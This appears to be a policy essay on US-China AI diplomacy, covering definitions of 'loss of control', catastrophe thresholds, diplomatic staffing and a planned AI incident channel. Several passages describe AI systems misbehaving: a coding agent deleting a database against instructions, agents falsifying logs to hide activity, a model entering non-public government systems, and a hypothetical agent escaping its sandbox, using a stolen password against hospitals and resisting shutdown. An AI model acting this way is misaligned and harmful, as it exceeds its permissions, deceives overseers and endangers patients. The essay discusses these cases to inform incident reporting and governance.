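Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI. Li therefore began with the ordinary meaning of "control" and with a description in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for power. Li defines an AI system as out of control if it "fails to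 operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

The word "or" makes the Chinese definition much broader. Suppose a company tells an AI system to run a warehouse efficiently, and the system starts cancelling customers' orders because an empty warehouse is easier to run. A manager notices and switches it off. This was a loss of control in the Chinese sense, because the system was not pursuing the intended objective. It apparently was not one in the American sense, because the manager could oversee the system and stop it, though someone could argue that the manager had failed to "direct" the system while it was cancelling orders.

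Li also counts it as a loss of control when terrorists use a model to learn how to make a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. The model has done what its user asked, but control over dangerous knowledge has been lost. Americans would normally call this misuse. A Chinese official who reported a "loss of control" through an incident channel might therefore mean a runaway system, a faulty one or a leak of weapons knowledge, and the American receiving the report would need to ask which.

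Li suggests that two tests from international law could apply by analogy to AI systems. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it helps to organise or plan the group's military actions as well as paying or equipping it. It has "effective control" of particular acts only if it gave direct orders for them. But lawyers use these tests to decide when a state is responsible for what a group does. A government whose AI weapon attacked the wrong country could argue under the stricter test that it was not to blame because it had not ordered the attack.

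The two published entries did not settle the terminology of "loss of control". Participants discussed it again in the fourteenth round of the dialogue, three weeks after the Americans added their entry, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The *Loss of Control Playbook*

The disagreement over "loss of control" does not follow national lines. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, collects definitions from laws, research papers and expert statements. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal applies the term to a system that pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended. This definition is closer to the Chinese one than to the American glossary's. Chinese and Western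 scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 used a much narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and pose catastrophic and existential risks.

Even texts that many experts negotiated together differ on what counts as losing control of AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a company's database after someone had told it to change nothing. The European wording arguably covers this case, but the international report's does not, because people regained control easily.

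Three invented cases show how far the definitions diverge.

| Case | American glossary | Chinese entry | EU code | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse system pursues the wrong goal, manager switches it off | Apparently not | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Model teaches a terrorist to make a weapon, as asked | Probably not | Yes, as loss of control over knowledge | Probably not | No |
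| System spreads to other companies' servers, engineers need a month to remove it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if there was no clear path to removing it |

Stix and colleagues propose that governments distinguish three degrees of loss of control instead of looking for a single boundary. A Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded Loss of Control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict Loss of Control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

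They derived these degrees from 130 publications, in which they found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They set the line between the Deviation and Bounded degrees at about $1.4 billion. They got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in a 2011 assessment to decide whether a cyberattack on data was a national event.

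The three degrees would be useful for an incident channel. Governments could keep a broad definition and attach different duties to each degree. A company would report a Deviation to its own regulator, and a government would warn other governments about anything worse. The warehouse case would then cause no diplomatic trouble, even if the two sides used different terms for it.

The evidence for the particular boundaries is weak, as the researchers partly acknowledge by calling them inexact. They plotted each scenario by its severity and by how hard it would be to stop, but used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so they measured only one thing. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so none of them illustrates a Deviation, the lowest degree and the one where the American and Chinese definitions differ most. An American threshold would also suit other countries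 badly. A loss of $1.4 billion is tiny for the United States but roughly a fifth of a year's economic output for Barbados.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, even if only temporarily.

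In a country of 100 million people, an event would have to permanently harm 20 million, or 20% of the population, to count as catastrophic. An event that harmed 19 million and disabled 49% of the infrastructure would not qualify. An event that harmed 15 million people in each of two such countries would not qualify either, despite the total of 30 million, because neither country would reach 20%. The threshold is about 68 million people for the United States and 280 million for China, but only 200,000 for a country of one million.

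The infrastructure test is much easier to meet, because a short interruption is enough. A power cut stopped trains, traffic lights and most mobile networks across Spain and Portugal for much of a day in April 2025. It had nothing to do with AI, but an AI-assisted attack with the same effects might count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody. That would depend largely on how officials measured "50% of national infrastructure", and the glossary gives no method. It also does not define "permanently harm", which could mean death, disability or perhaps the loss of a livelihood.

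The American experts define an existential risk by applying the same percentages to the whole world, so an event would have to harm about 1.6 billion people to qualify. Many philosophers use "existential" only for extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and Stix and colleagues' *Playbook* uses "existential catastrophe" in much the same way for the upper end of its scale. An event that permanently injured a quarter of humanity, but from which humanity as a whole recovered, would be existential in the American glossary but not in the *Playbook*.

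The American numbers may help experts discuss priorities, but they would make a poor trigger for a red line. A government that was only required to act against catastrophic risks could ignore an AI-designed disease likely to kill 10 million Americans.

### Definitions that governments have already shared

Governments have sometimes agreed on joint definitions. The most successful one for AI is the OECD's definition of an "AI system", adopted in 2019 and revised in November 2023. In short, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can influence its surroundings. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI use nearly the same words. The US Congress used a definition similar to the 2019 version in a law passed in early 2021.

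Legislators can therefore agree on what AI is when they want compatible laws. But this definition only identifies which systems a law might apply to. It includes ordinary spam filters, and it doesn't help legislators decide when self-replication or loss of control has occurred.

China does not belong to the OECD, and the Chinese glossary defines AI differently, as the "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence. A treaty with this definition, read literally, would apply to theories as well as machines. The American experts also chose a different definition from the OECD's, a Pentagon text that describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. If two parts of the American government can work with different definitions of AI, two countries probably can too, provided they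 agree on which systems a particular rule covers.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, told the webinar that another joint text had encouraged the Chinese team: the glossary of nuclear terms by the five recognised nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Xiao said it came out in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions, though the five governments had already published a glossary in 2015. China led the working group, and the text appeared in the languages of all five countries. The glossary shows that rivals can write official definitions together, even on a subject as sensitive as nuclear weapons, if they are willing to spend years on it.

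The nuclear glossary, however, is a poor precedent for finishing the vocabulary first. By 2015 the United States and Russia had been signing arms control treaties for more than forty years. The glossary did not preserve those treaties either. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

### How far the two sides have converged

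American and Chinese experts already agree on most technical terms. Both glossaries use almost identical words to define an unmanned system as an electro-mechanical system with no human operator on board that can exert its power to perform designed missions. Both entries on deep learning describe training neural networks with many layers. The Chinese experts take their account of an AI system's life cycle from an international standard, written by a committee in which both countries participate. Engineers in both countries read the same papers and use the same standards, so they shared much of this vocabulary before the dialogue began.

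Some of the remaining confusion is between the American entries themselves. The entry on unmanned systems, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes missiles, but the entry on guided missiles, from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, calls a guided missile an "unmanned vehicle". American negotiators would have to resolve this within their own government before discussing it with anyone else.

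Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which makes some AI terms hard to translate. In English, AI safety usually concerns accidents and systems that behave badly, while security concerns attackers. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, a translator who used *anquan* both times would have made the two names identical. Interpreters can add a few words to clarify the meaning if they know which one the speaker intended.

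Lu Chuanying observes in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across many kinds of task. Many American proposals treat the arrival of such AI as the point at which the greatest dangers begin. A red line that referred to it would require Chinese officials to adopt a concept they do not explicitly use in their own strategy.

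Even "red line" has more than one meaning. In the joint article with Sisson, Sun uses it for military applications of AI that the major powers should agree to forbid. Xiao, who works at the same research centre as Sun, uses it in the article for sensitive areas in which the two countries should accept that they cannot cooperate. If a Chinese official proposed talks on "AI red lines", it would be sensible for an American to ask which meaning the official intended.

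For both autonomous weapons and loss of control, one side's definition almost entirely contains the other's. Any weapon with China's five features is an autonomous weapon in the American glossary. The American experts count a system as out of control only if humans cannot direct or oversee it, and such a system very likely meets the Chinese definition too. Negotiators could therefore write a rule for the cases that both definitions include. Such a rule would be useful for loss of control, since a ban on releasing systems that nobody can shut down would deal with the most dangerous cases. It would achieve little on weapons, because hardly any army wants the machines that meet both definitions.

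"Meaningful human control" is harder to agree on because neither the American nor the Chinese definition contains the other. The experts would need to combine the two or write a new one. The missile that chooses which warship to strike is an example of what a government might lose under a combined definition.

### Official positions behind the glossaries

An entry reveals more about a government if it quotes an official document. When the American experts quote the Pentagon's directive, or the Chinese experts quote China's 2022 working paper, they show what an official body had written at that date. The American definition of loss of control cites no source and seems to be the experts' own. Official usage can also change suddenly, as it did when the Trump administration began to call all AI "super intelligence" in September 2026.

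The dialogue is possible because it is informal, but that also limits what outsiders can learn from it. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant David Edelman describes Track II as a place to explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials in Beijing may have read Li's definition and approved of it, or may never have seen it.

Governments can also have a stake in how terms are defined. Dong Ting described work on terminology in the webinar as a way to reduce misperception, but argued in a September 2025 article for Tsinghua CISS that uncertainty about AI had turned the assessment of its risks into "strategic gamesmanship". For example, when Americans talk about existential risks from frontier models, they present American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. A government that takes this view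 may fully understand a definition and still resist it because of who would benefit.

The experts do not think they have finished defining terms. In the joint article, Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, lists mutual definitions of dangerous military actions and a shared classification of AI failures and incidents among the steps the two countries should explore. One of his proposed definitions would distinguish intentional disruption of a military system from accidental or unauthorised disruption. Officials might need to make that distinction within minutes during a crisis, but a definition would help only if they could also find out which kind of disruption had occurred.

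## Which governments have people able to negotiate on AI

Most of the experts who wrote the glossaries work outside government, so their dialogue shows little about whom governments could send to a negotiation. Several dozen states now have diplomats who specialise in technology, so some AI diplomats already exist. It is harder to say how many of them could negotiate a red line, because governments announce appointments but rarely say much about the appointees' skills.

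### Technology ambassadors

Denmark appointed the first technology ambassador in 2017. The ambassador's team works from Copenhagen and Silicon Valley and mixes career diplomats with technology and security specialists, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*. It deals directly with companies and promotes Danish positions on AI in the EU, NATO and the UN. Denmark and Australia have hosted a yearly retreat for cyber and technology ambassadors since 2019, and in 2022 they set up a formal network with more than 20 countries, according to the ministry. More than 30 countries now attend the retreat.

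Other counts are higher. In 2023 DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats in digital policy, found 63 countries with a presence in Silicon Valley, including 24 of the EU's 27 members (Desmarais, *'Techplomacy'*, 2024). The World Economic Forum (2023) counted about 20 technology envoys among more than 70 consulates in the area. The totals differ mostly because each source counts different things. DiploFoundation's *Tech Diplomacy Practice in Bay Area report* (2023) acknowledges that "tech diplomacy" has no established definition, and some countries, such as Japan, are there mainly to promote trade.

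Diplomatic posts in Silicon Valley are also designed for dealing with companies. DiploFoundation's director, Jovan Kurbalija, told Desmarais that Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with technology companies because that is the EU's responsibility. Denmark's ambassador can still influence the EU's position. But the 24 EU members in the count may amount to a single negotiating party on commercial AI, while each still represents itself on military AI.

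Japan has the most ambitious plan. In November 2025 its foreign ministry began choosing an AI official for each of its 156 embassies and 11 delegations to international organisations, according to The Japan News' *'AI Officials' to Be Assigned to Embassies to Gather Information* (2025). These 167 officials will collect information, help Japanese AI companies expand abroad and join discussions on humanitarian rules for military AI. Officials with so many duties probably won't become experts on AI self-replication, but they can help the ministry quickly find out what other governments think of a draft agreement.

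An AI envoy may also have little authority to negotiate. In July 2026 South Africa named the technology entrepreneur Mariéme Jamme as its special envoy for technology and AI. The announcement, made by the minister for women, youth and people with disabilities, described the role as "honorary, strategic and non-executive" (Bizcommunity's *South Africa names Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* (2026)). Jamme may be an effective advocate for African interests, but an honorary envoy is unlikely to have the authority to commit a government to a prohibition.

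### The State Department's digital bureau

The United States built up a team of digital diplomats and then broke up much of it. The State Department created its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in 2022 and had it report to the deputy secretary. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio moved the bureau under the department's economic growth office, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). A week later, the Government Accountability Office told a House subcommittee that the bureau had advanced global cyber policy but still faced challenges (*Cyber Diplomacy*, 2025).

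In July the department cut around 1,350 positions. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025), citing unnamed officials and an unofficial tally, reported that the bureau's office for relations with individual countries and regions lost about five people, roughly half its staff. Liesyl Franz, a senior official with more than 20 years' experience of cyber policy, received a termination notice, though another source said the department had put her on leave. The bureau had also expected to take in AI specialists and quantum scientists from two other offices, but the department largely eliminated both. A former official pointed out that such people could earn far more in the private sector, which suggests they will be hard to replace.

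The reorganisation divided the bureau into three. One part became the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the department launched in March 2026 with five offices, including one for disruptive technology. A career diplomat, Anny Vu, leads it and reports to the under secretary for arms control and international security. The department has not disclosed the new bureau's budget or staffing, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. On paper, the bureau is better placed to work on red lines than an economic office, since the same under secretary handles arms control. But the department was also merging its arms control and nonproliferation offices, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*.

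The post of US ambassador for cyber and digital policy stayed empty for about a year and a half, until the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady in August 2026. At his hearing in April, senators asked whether the United States should send advanced chips to China. "I don't have a strong point of view on that topic yet," Cassady replied, promising to develop one very quickly. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, questions how much influence the role still has.

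The United States has many more AI experts than any country that might want an ambassador like Denmark's. It lost diplomatic staff because its leaders chose to shrink the State Department, so the shortage reflects their priorities more than any difficulty finding suitable people.

### The 118 absent states

The most widely quoted count of who takes part in AI diplomacy comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of seven initiatives outside the UN, and another 21 in only one. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The report counted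 a state only if it had endorsed or joined an initiative itself, not if it merely belonged to the European Union or the African Union.

| UN regional group | States | Absent from all seven | Share absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

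The regional gap is very large, but the advisory body's method makes it look like stronger evidence about negotiating ability than it is. The seven countries that took part in everything are the members of the G7, because no other country could have joined the G7's statement. A government cannot get into the G7 or the G20 by training more diplomats. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Including any of these would have reduced the 118 non-participants to almost none, although a state can join a consensus at the UN without sending anyone who understands the text.

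Attendance has improved much since then. The Geneva dialogue in July 2026 was the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN members alongside companies and researchers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and some of them would probably come off the list of 118 if the advisory body counted again. However, the Geneva dialogue does not negotiate rules. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), judged that more than 100 countries still had no meaningful voice, even after India and the African Union had helped to shape the Paris summit.

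The preparations for Geneva give some evidence that governments feel they lack capacity. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. But "capacity" also covers computing power, education and money, so a government that ranked it first may have wanted data centres more than negotiators.

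Some governments have also had reasons to avoid talks on AI safety. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations for the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries pushed back against including AI safety. Some suspected that rich countries would use it to block their access to the technology, as they felt rich countries had done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those delegations had people who understood the proposal and its risks for their countries. Dwan also dates UN discussions of AI to 2013, when an expert reporting to the Human Rights Council raised the problem of autonomous weapons. Many diplomats have therefore worked on AI for years under headings such as disarmament, human rights or development, and a count of technology ambassadors misses most of them.

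### Safety institutes

Government AI safety and security institutes supply much of the technical knowledge that foreign ministries lack. Their staff test models, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and help write national safety procedures. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. Members have since tested models together, which is useful practice for any agreement that relies on a common test. But the institutes are evaluators, and their governments have not authorised them to negotiate prohibitions.

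China was not among the founders. Its counterpart, CnAISDA, brings together existing Chinese research institutions. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Chinese companies renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name in 2025, but DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, did not join them.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But when President Trump set up a voluntary system in June 2026 to give the government access to models before release, he put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. CAISI's parent body has only a consultative role.

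Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute on advanced AI. It finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, let alone for diplomacy with China to reduce the risks. China has a similar problem, with at least eight bodies involved, including the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the military. In both countries, the officials who can test a model are often not the ones with the authority to make promises about it, and appointing another ambassador would not change that.

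### Unofficial dialogues, companies and training

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel in the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). Several have produced agreed statements, including the 2024 Beijing statement, and ITU says such dialogues have informed later official talks. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official US-China meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The same experts can attend more than one dialogue, so 12 dialogues do not necessarily mean 12 separate teams.

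Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people who work on AI safety or in Track II dialogues. They rated 12 possible topics for official talks by value and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The AI group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the difference is plausible because former officials have watched talks collapse over Taiwan and Track II experts rarely need a defence ministry to approve a text.

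Tsinghua CISS argues in a Chinese-language commentary that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle is now political. CISS co-runs one of the expert dialogues, so it has some reason to think the experts have done their part, but Kimmel's former officials also seem to think politics is the harder problem.

Company staff are the other large source of expertise. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to the G7 summit in June 2026, where they discussed regulation with the leaders over lunch. Governments probably cannot write sensible rules on model behaviour without help from company staff, but they also need advisers who can tell when a company calls a rule unworkable only because it would be expensive. A US national security memorandum from the same month proposed a reserve of AI specialists from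 the private sector. That might help if some of the specialists advised negotiators, though the memorandum covers national security work in general.

Training figures can easily overstate how many government staff could negotiate on AI. The State Department has introduced about 55,000 people to generative AI in two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a summary of a webcast with a software vendor. These employees learned to use an AI tool at work. A diplomat can be very good at that without knowing how to tell whether another country's model can copy itself.

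At a conference in Baku in November 2026, Simon Saneback of the Tech Diplomacy Global Institute said that every foreign ministry needs people who speak the languages of both diplomacy and technology, and that most ministries "were never designed for this kind of engagement" (Report's *Tech diplomacy now central to foreign policy, TDGI executive says* (2026)). His institute has an interest in promoting technology diplomacy, but the American cuts suggest that he has a point.

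### The arms control agency of 1961

Nuclear diplomacy also began without a dedicated institution. The United States created its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, sixteen years after the first atomic bomb and two years before the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The important treaties came after the agency was created, which could be an argument for preparing first. The agency's director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation to SALT I.

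But American diplomats did not wait for the agency. Talks on a test ban began in 1958, after Western and Soviet-bloc scientists had met in Geneva to discuss how to detect explosions. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions on the continent. They gave up little by accepting that red line, since nobody had much military use for Antarctica, and it came with a clear boundary and a right of inspection. The harder limits took longer, and the agency's staff could help by the time they were negotiated.

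The comparison is imperfect because the American government paid many of the scientists who understood the bomb, so it could assign a weapons physicist to a delegation. People in private companies and universities hold much of the equivalent knowledge about AI, and Kimmel says Washington and Beijing are both still in the early stages of recruiting them.

### How many people a negotiation needs

These counts don't measure whether a delegation could do its job, and a small delegation may be enough. The State Department's bilateral office had only about ten people before the cuts, and experts from 20 countries wrote the 2015 cyberspace norms. A few officials with authority, a lawyer and some technical advisers could probably negotiate a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. A ban on AI self-replication would need more specialists to design the tests and judge disputed results.

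A government may have the right people and still not use them. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for such emergencies. The Chinese military did not connect the call, although it had officers who could have answered.

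## What the United States and China have agreed in direct talks

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and authorised official talks on the dangers of AI. Since then, the two governments have agreed in writing on one promise about nuclear weapons, an official dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. American officials also report a spoken understanding about military decisions.

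### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led a large American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes but soon lost them (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese delegation dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the American rules that keep the most advanced chips out of China.

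Better definitions probably would not have made the meeting succeed. An official can understand what "runaway AI" means and still think it too remote to discuss, and the complaint about chips concerned an American policy that both sides understood well. Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". This is an American view, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently.

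The choice of delegates was part of the problem. MacCarthy and Schonander blamed the mismatch between American technical specialists and Chinese foreign policy officials. This is some of the best evidence from these talks for the complaint that governments lack AI diplomats. But if China had sent engineers, they would still have represented a government that wanted the chips.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

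Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation is a political commitment, and neither government defined "human control".

The text that Biden and Xi approved is narrower than many descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times, for example, calls it an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect an attack and the software that presents a leader with options. Suppose an AI system mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack and recommended retaliation, and a president accepted the advice within five minutes. This would comply with the approved text because a human made the decision, but it would violate the agreement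 as the newspaper describes it.

An essay published by the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American group that favours a restrained foreign policy, called the emphasis on human control a "modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control talks. Few talks followed at first. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested. The talks stopped because the new administration had other priorities, soon after the two sides had agreed a text without settling its main term.

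### The decision to start again

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing over the model's hacking abilities had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel, though a senior official said its form was still undecided. Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI.

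Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would open an official dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from DigiChina at Stanford University, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

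Opinion in China was divided. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) welcomed the visit for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. Asia Times (2026) reported that other Chinese commentators and state media suspected Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the outcome.

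### The September dialogue and its two names

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first dialogue on 20 September 2026. They agreed to hold regular dialogues and set up an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent wanted to discuss protocols afterwards so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and attacks by non-state groups.

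Bessent and He are economic policymakers, not AI specialists. They held the dialogue during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites the Chinese commerce ministry. Both have far more authority than a typical technology envoy, but because they were also discussing tariffs, the AI talks may suffer when the trade talks do.

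Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House published its account of the results late on Friday, 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both accounts.

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
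| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two passages are nearly identical apart from the name and one preposition, so officials had evidently agreed on the content. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". If Xi did agree, the Chinese government disregarded the agreement within hours. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump wanted the new name because he thinks "artificial" suggests something fake.

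The difference in names does not seem to have mattered so far. Both governments knew which technology they were discussing, and they continued to prepare for the November exchange while Bessent said "SI" and Xi said "AI". The United States and nine other countries also used different names when they signed a declaration on AI supply chains in San Francisco on 15 November. They added a footnote explaining that some signers call the technology artificial intelligence (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

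Different uses of the word "superintelligence" could matter in a prohibition. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to "ban artificial superintelligence", by which she means AI far more capable than people. It also quoted Trump calling superintelligence "almost completely good", by which he means AI in general. A ban on superintelligence in Trump's sense would cover all AI, including spam filters. The drafters of an agreement would need to specify which systems it covers, as they should in any case.

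### What the channel still lacks

The two governments have said very little about how the incident channel will work. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not specify what would count as an incident. Bessent has spoken of swift warnings about serious incidents involving either country's models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was still no public information in mid-November about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what the two sides should do after a warning.

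*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) found no operational criteria anywhere for deciding when national authorities should alert other governments to an AI incident, so officials could not simply have borrowed them. The paper proposed a set that countries could share while still choosing their own responses.

The governments' announcements also don't require AI developers to report incidents, although a developer will often be the first to know that something has gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country first needs a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the work.

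China's negotiators seem to have noticed the same gaps. People involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that they had very little time in September and planned to discuss specific questions in November. The account suggested defining "major risk" and deciding which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on what to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

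American analysts have proposed a looser arrangement. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, which officials would maintain through routine, non-emergency messages. The two governments could agree on every definition and still disagree about whether they are obliged to warn each other.

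### One incident, hour by hour

A hypothetical incident shows how much the missing details matter. An American company is testing an AI agent overnight. At 1 a.m. the agent escapes from the test environment and, looking for more computing power, uses a stolen password to enter the servers of a Chinese hospital group. The company's engineers notice at 7 a.m. but cannot shut it down. At 11 a.m. the hospitals' systems crash, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

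This is plausible. In the Hugging Face break-in, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's article on the channel, which cites Reuters. In a separate case in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported.

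The trigger the governments choose determines when American officials should warn Beijing. The table assumes the company tells its government as soon as the engineers notice.

| Possible trigger | Source | Earliest warning | Time before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters systems in the other country without permission | Triolo | 7:00 | 4 hours |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Kyle Chan of Brookings | 11:00 | None |
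| A threat to national security | American proposal at the September talks, as Stan describes it | Whenever officials decide that it is one | Possibly no warning at all |

Triolo's trigger gives the hospitals four hours to disconnect their servers. It would also produce many more messages, including some about break-ins that harmed nobody, and officials might stop reading them carefully. Chan's trigger would produce fewer, but in this case the hospitals would already know everything in the message to the Chinese government except who was responsible.

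If the company spends a day investigating before it tells anyone, the American government learns about the agent at 7:00 the next morning, 20 hours after the crash. The government can't send a warning before then, whatever the trigger is. For this incident, requiring the company to report within an hour would help more than defining "incident" exactly.

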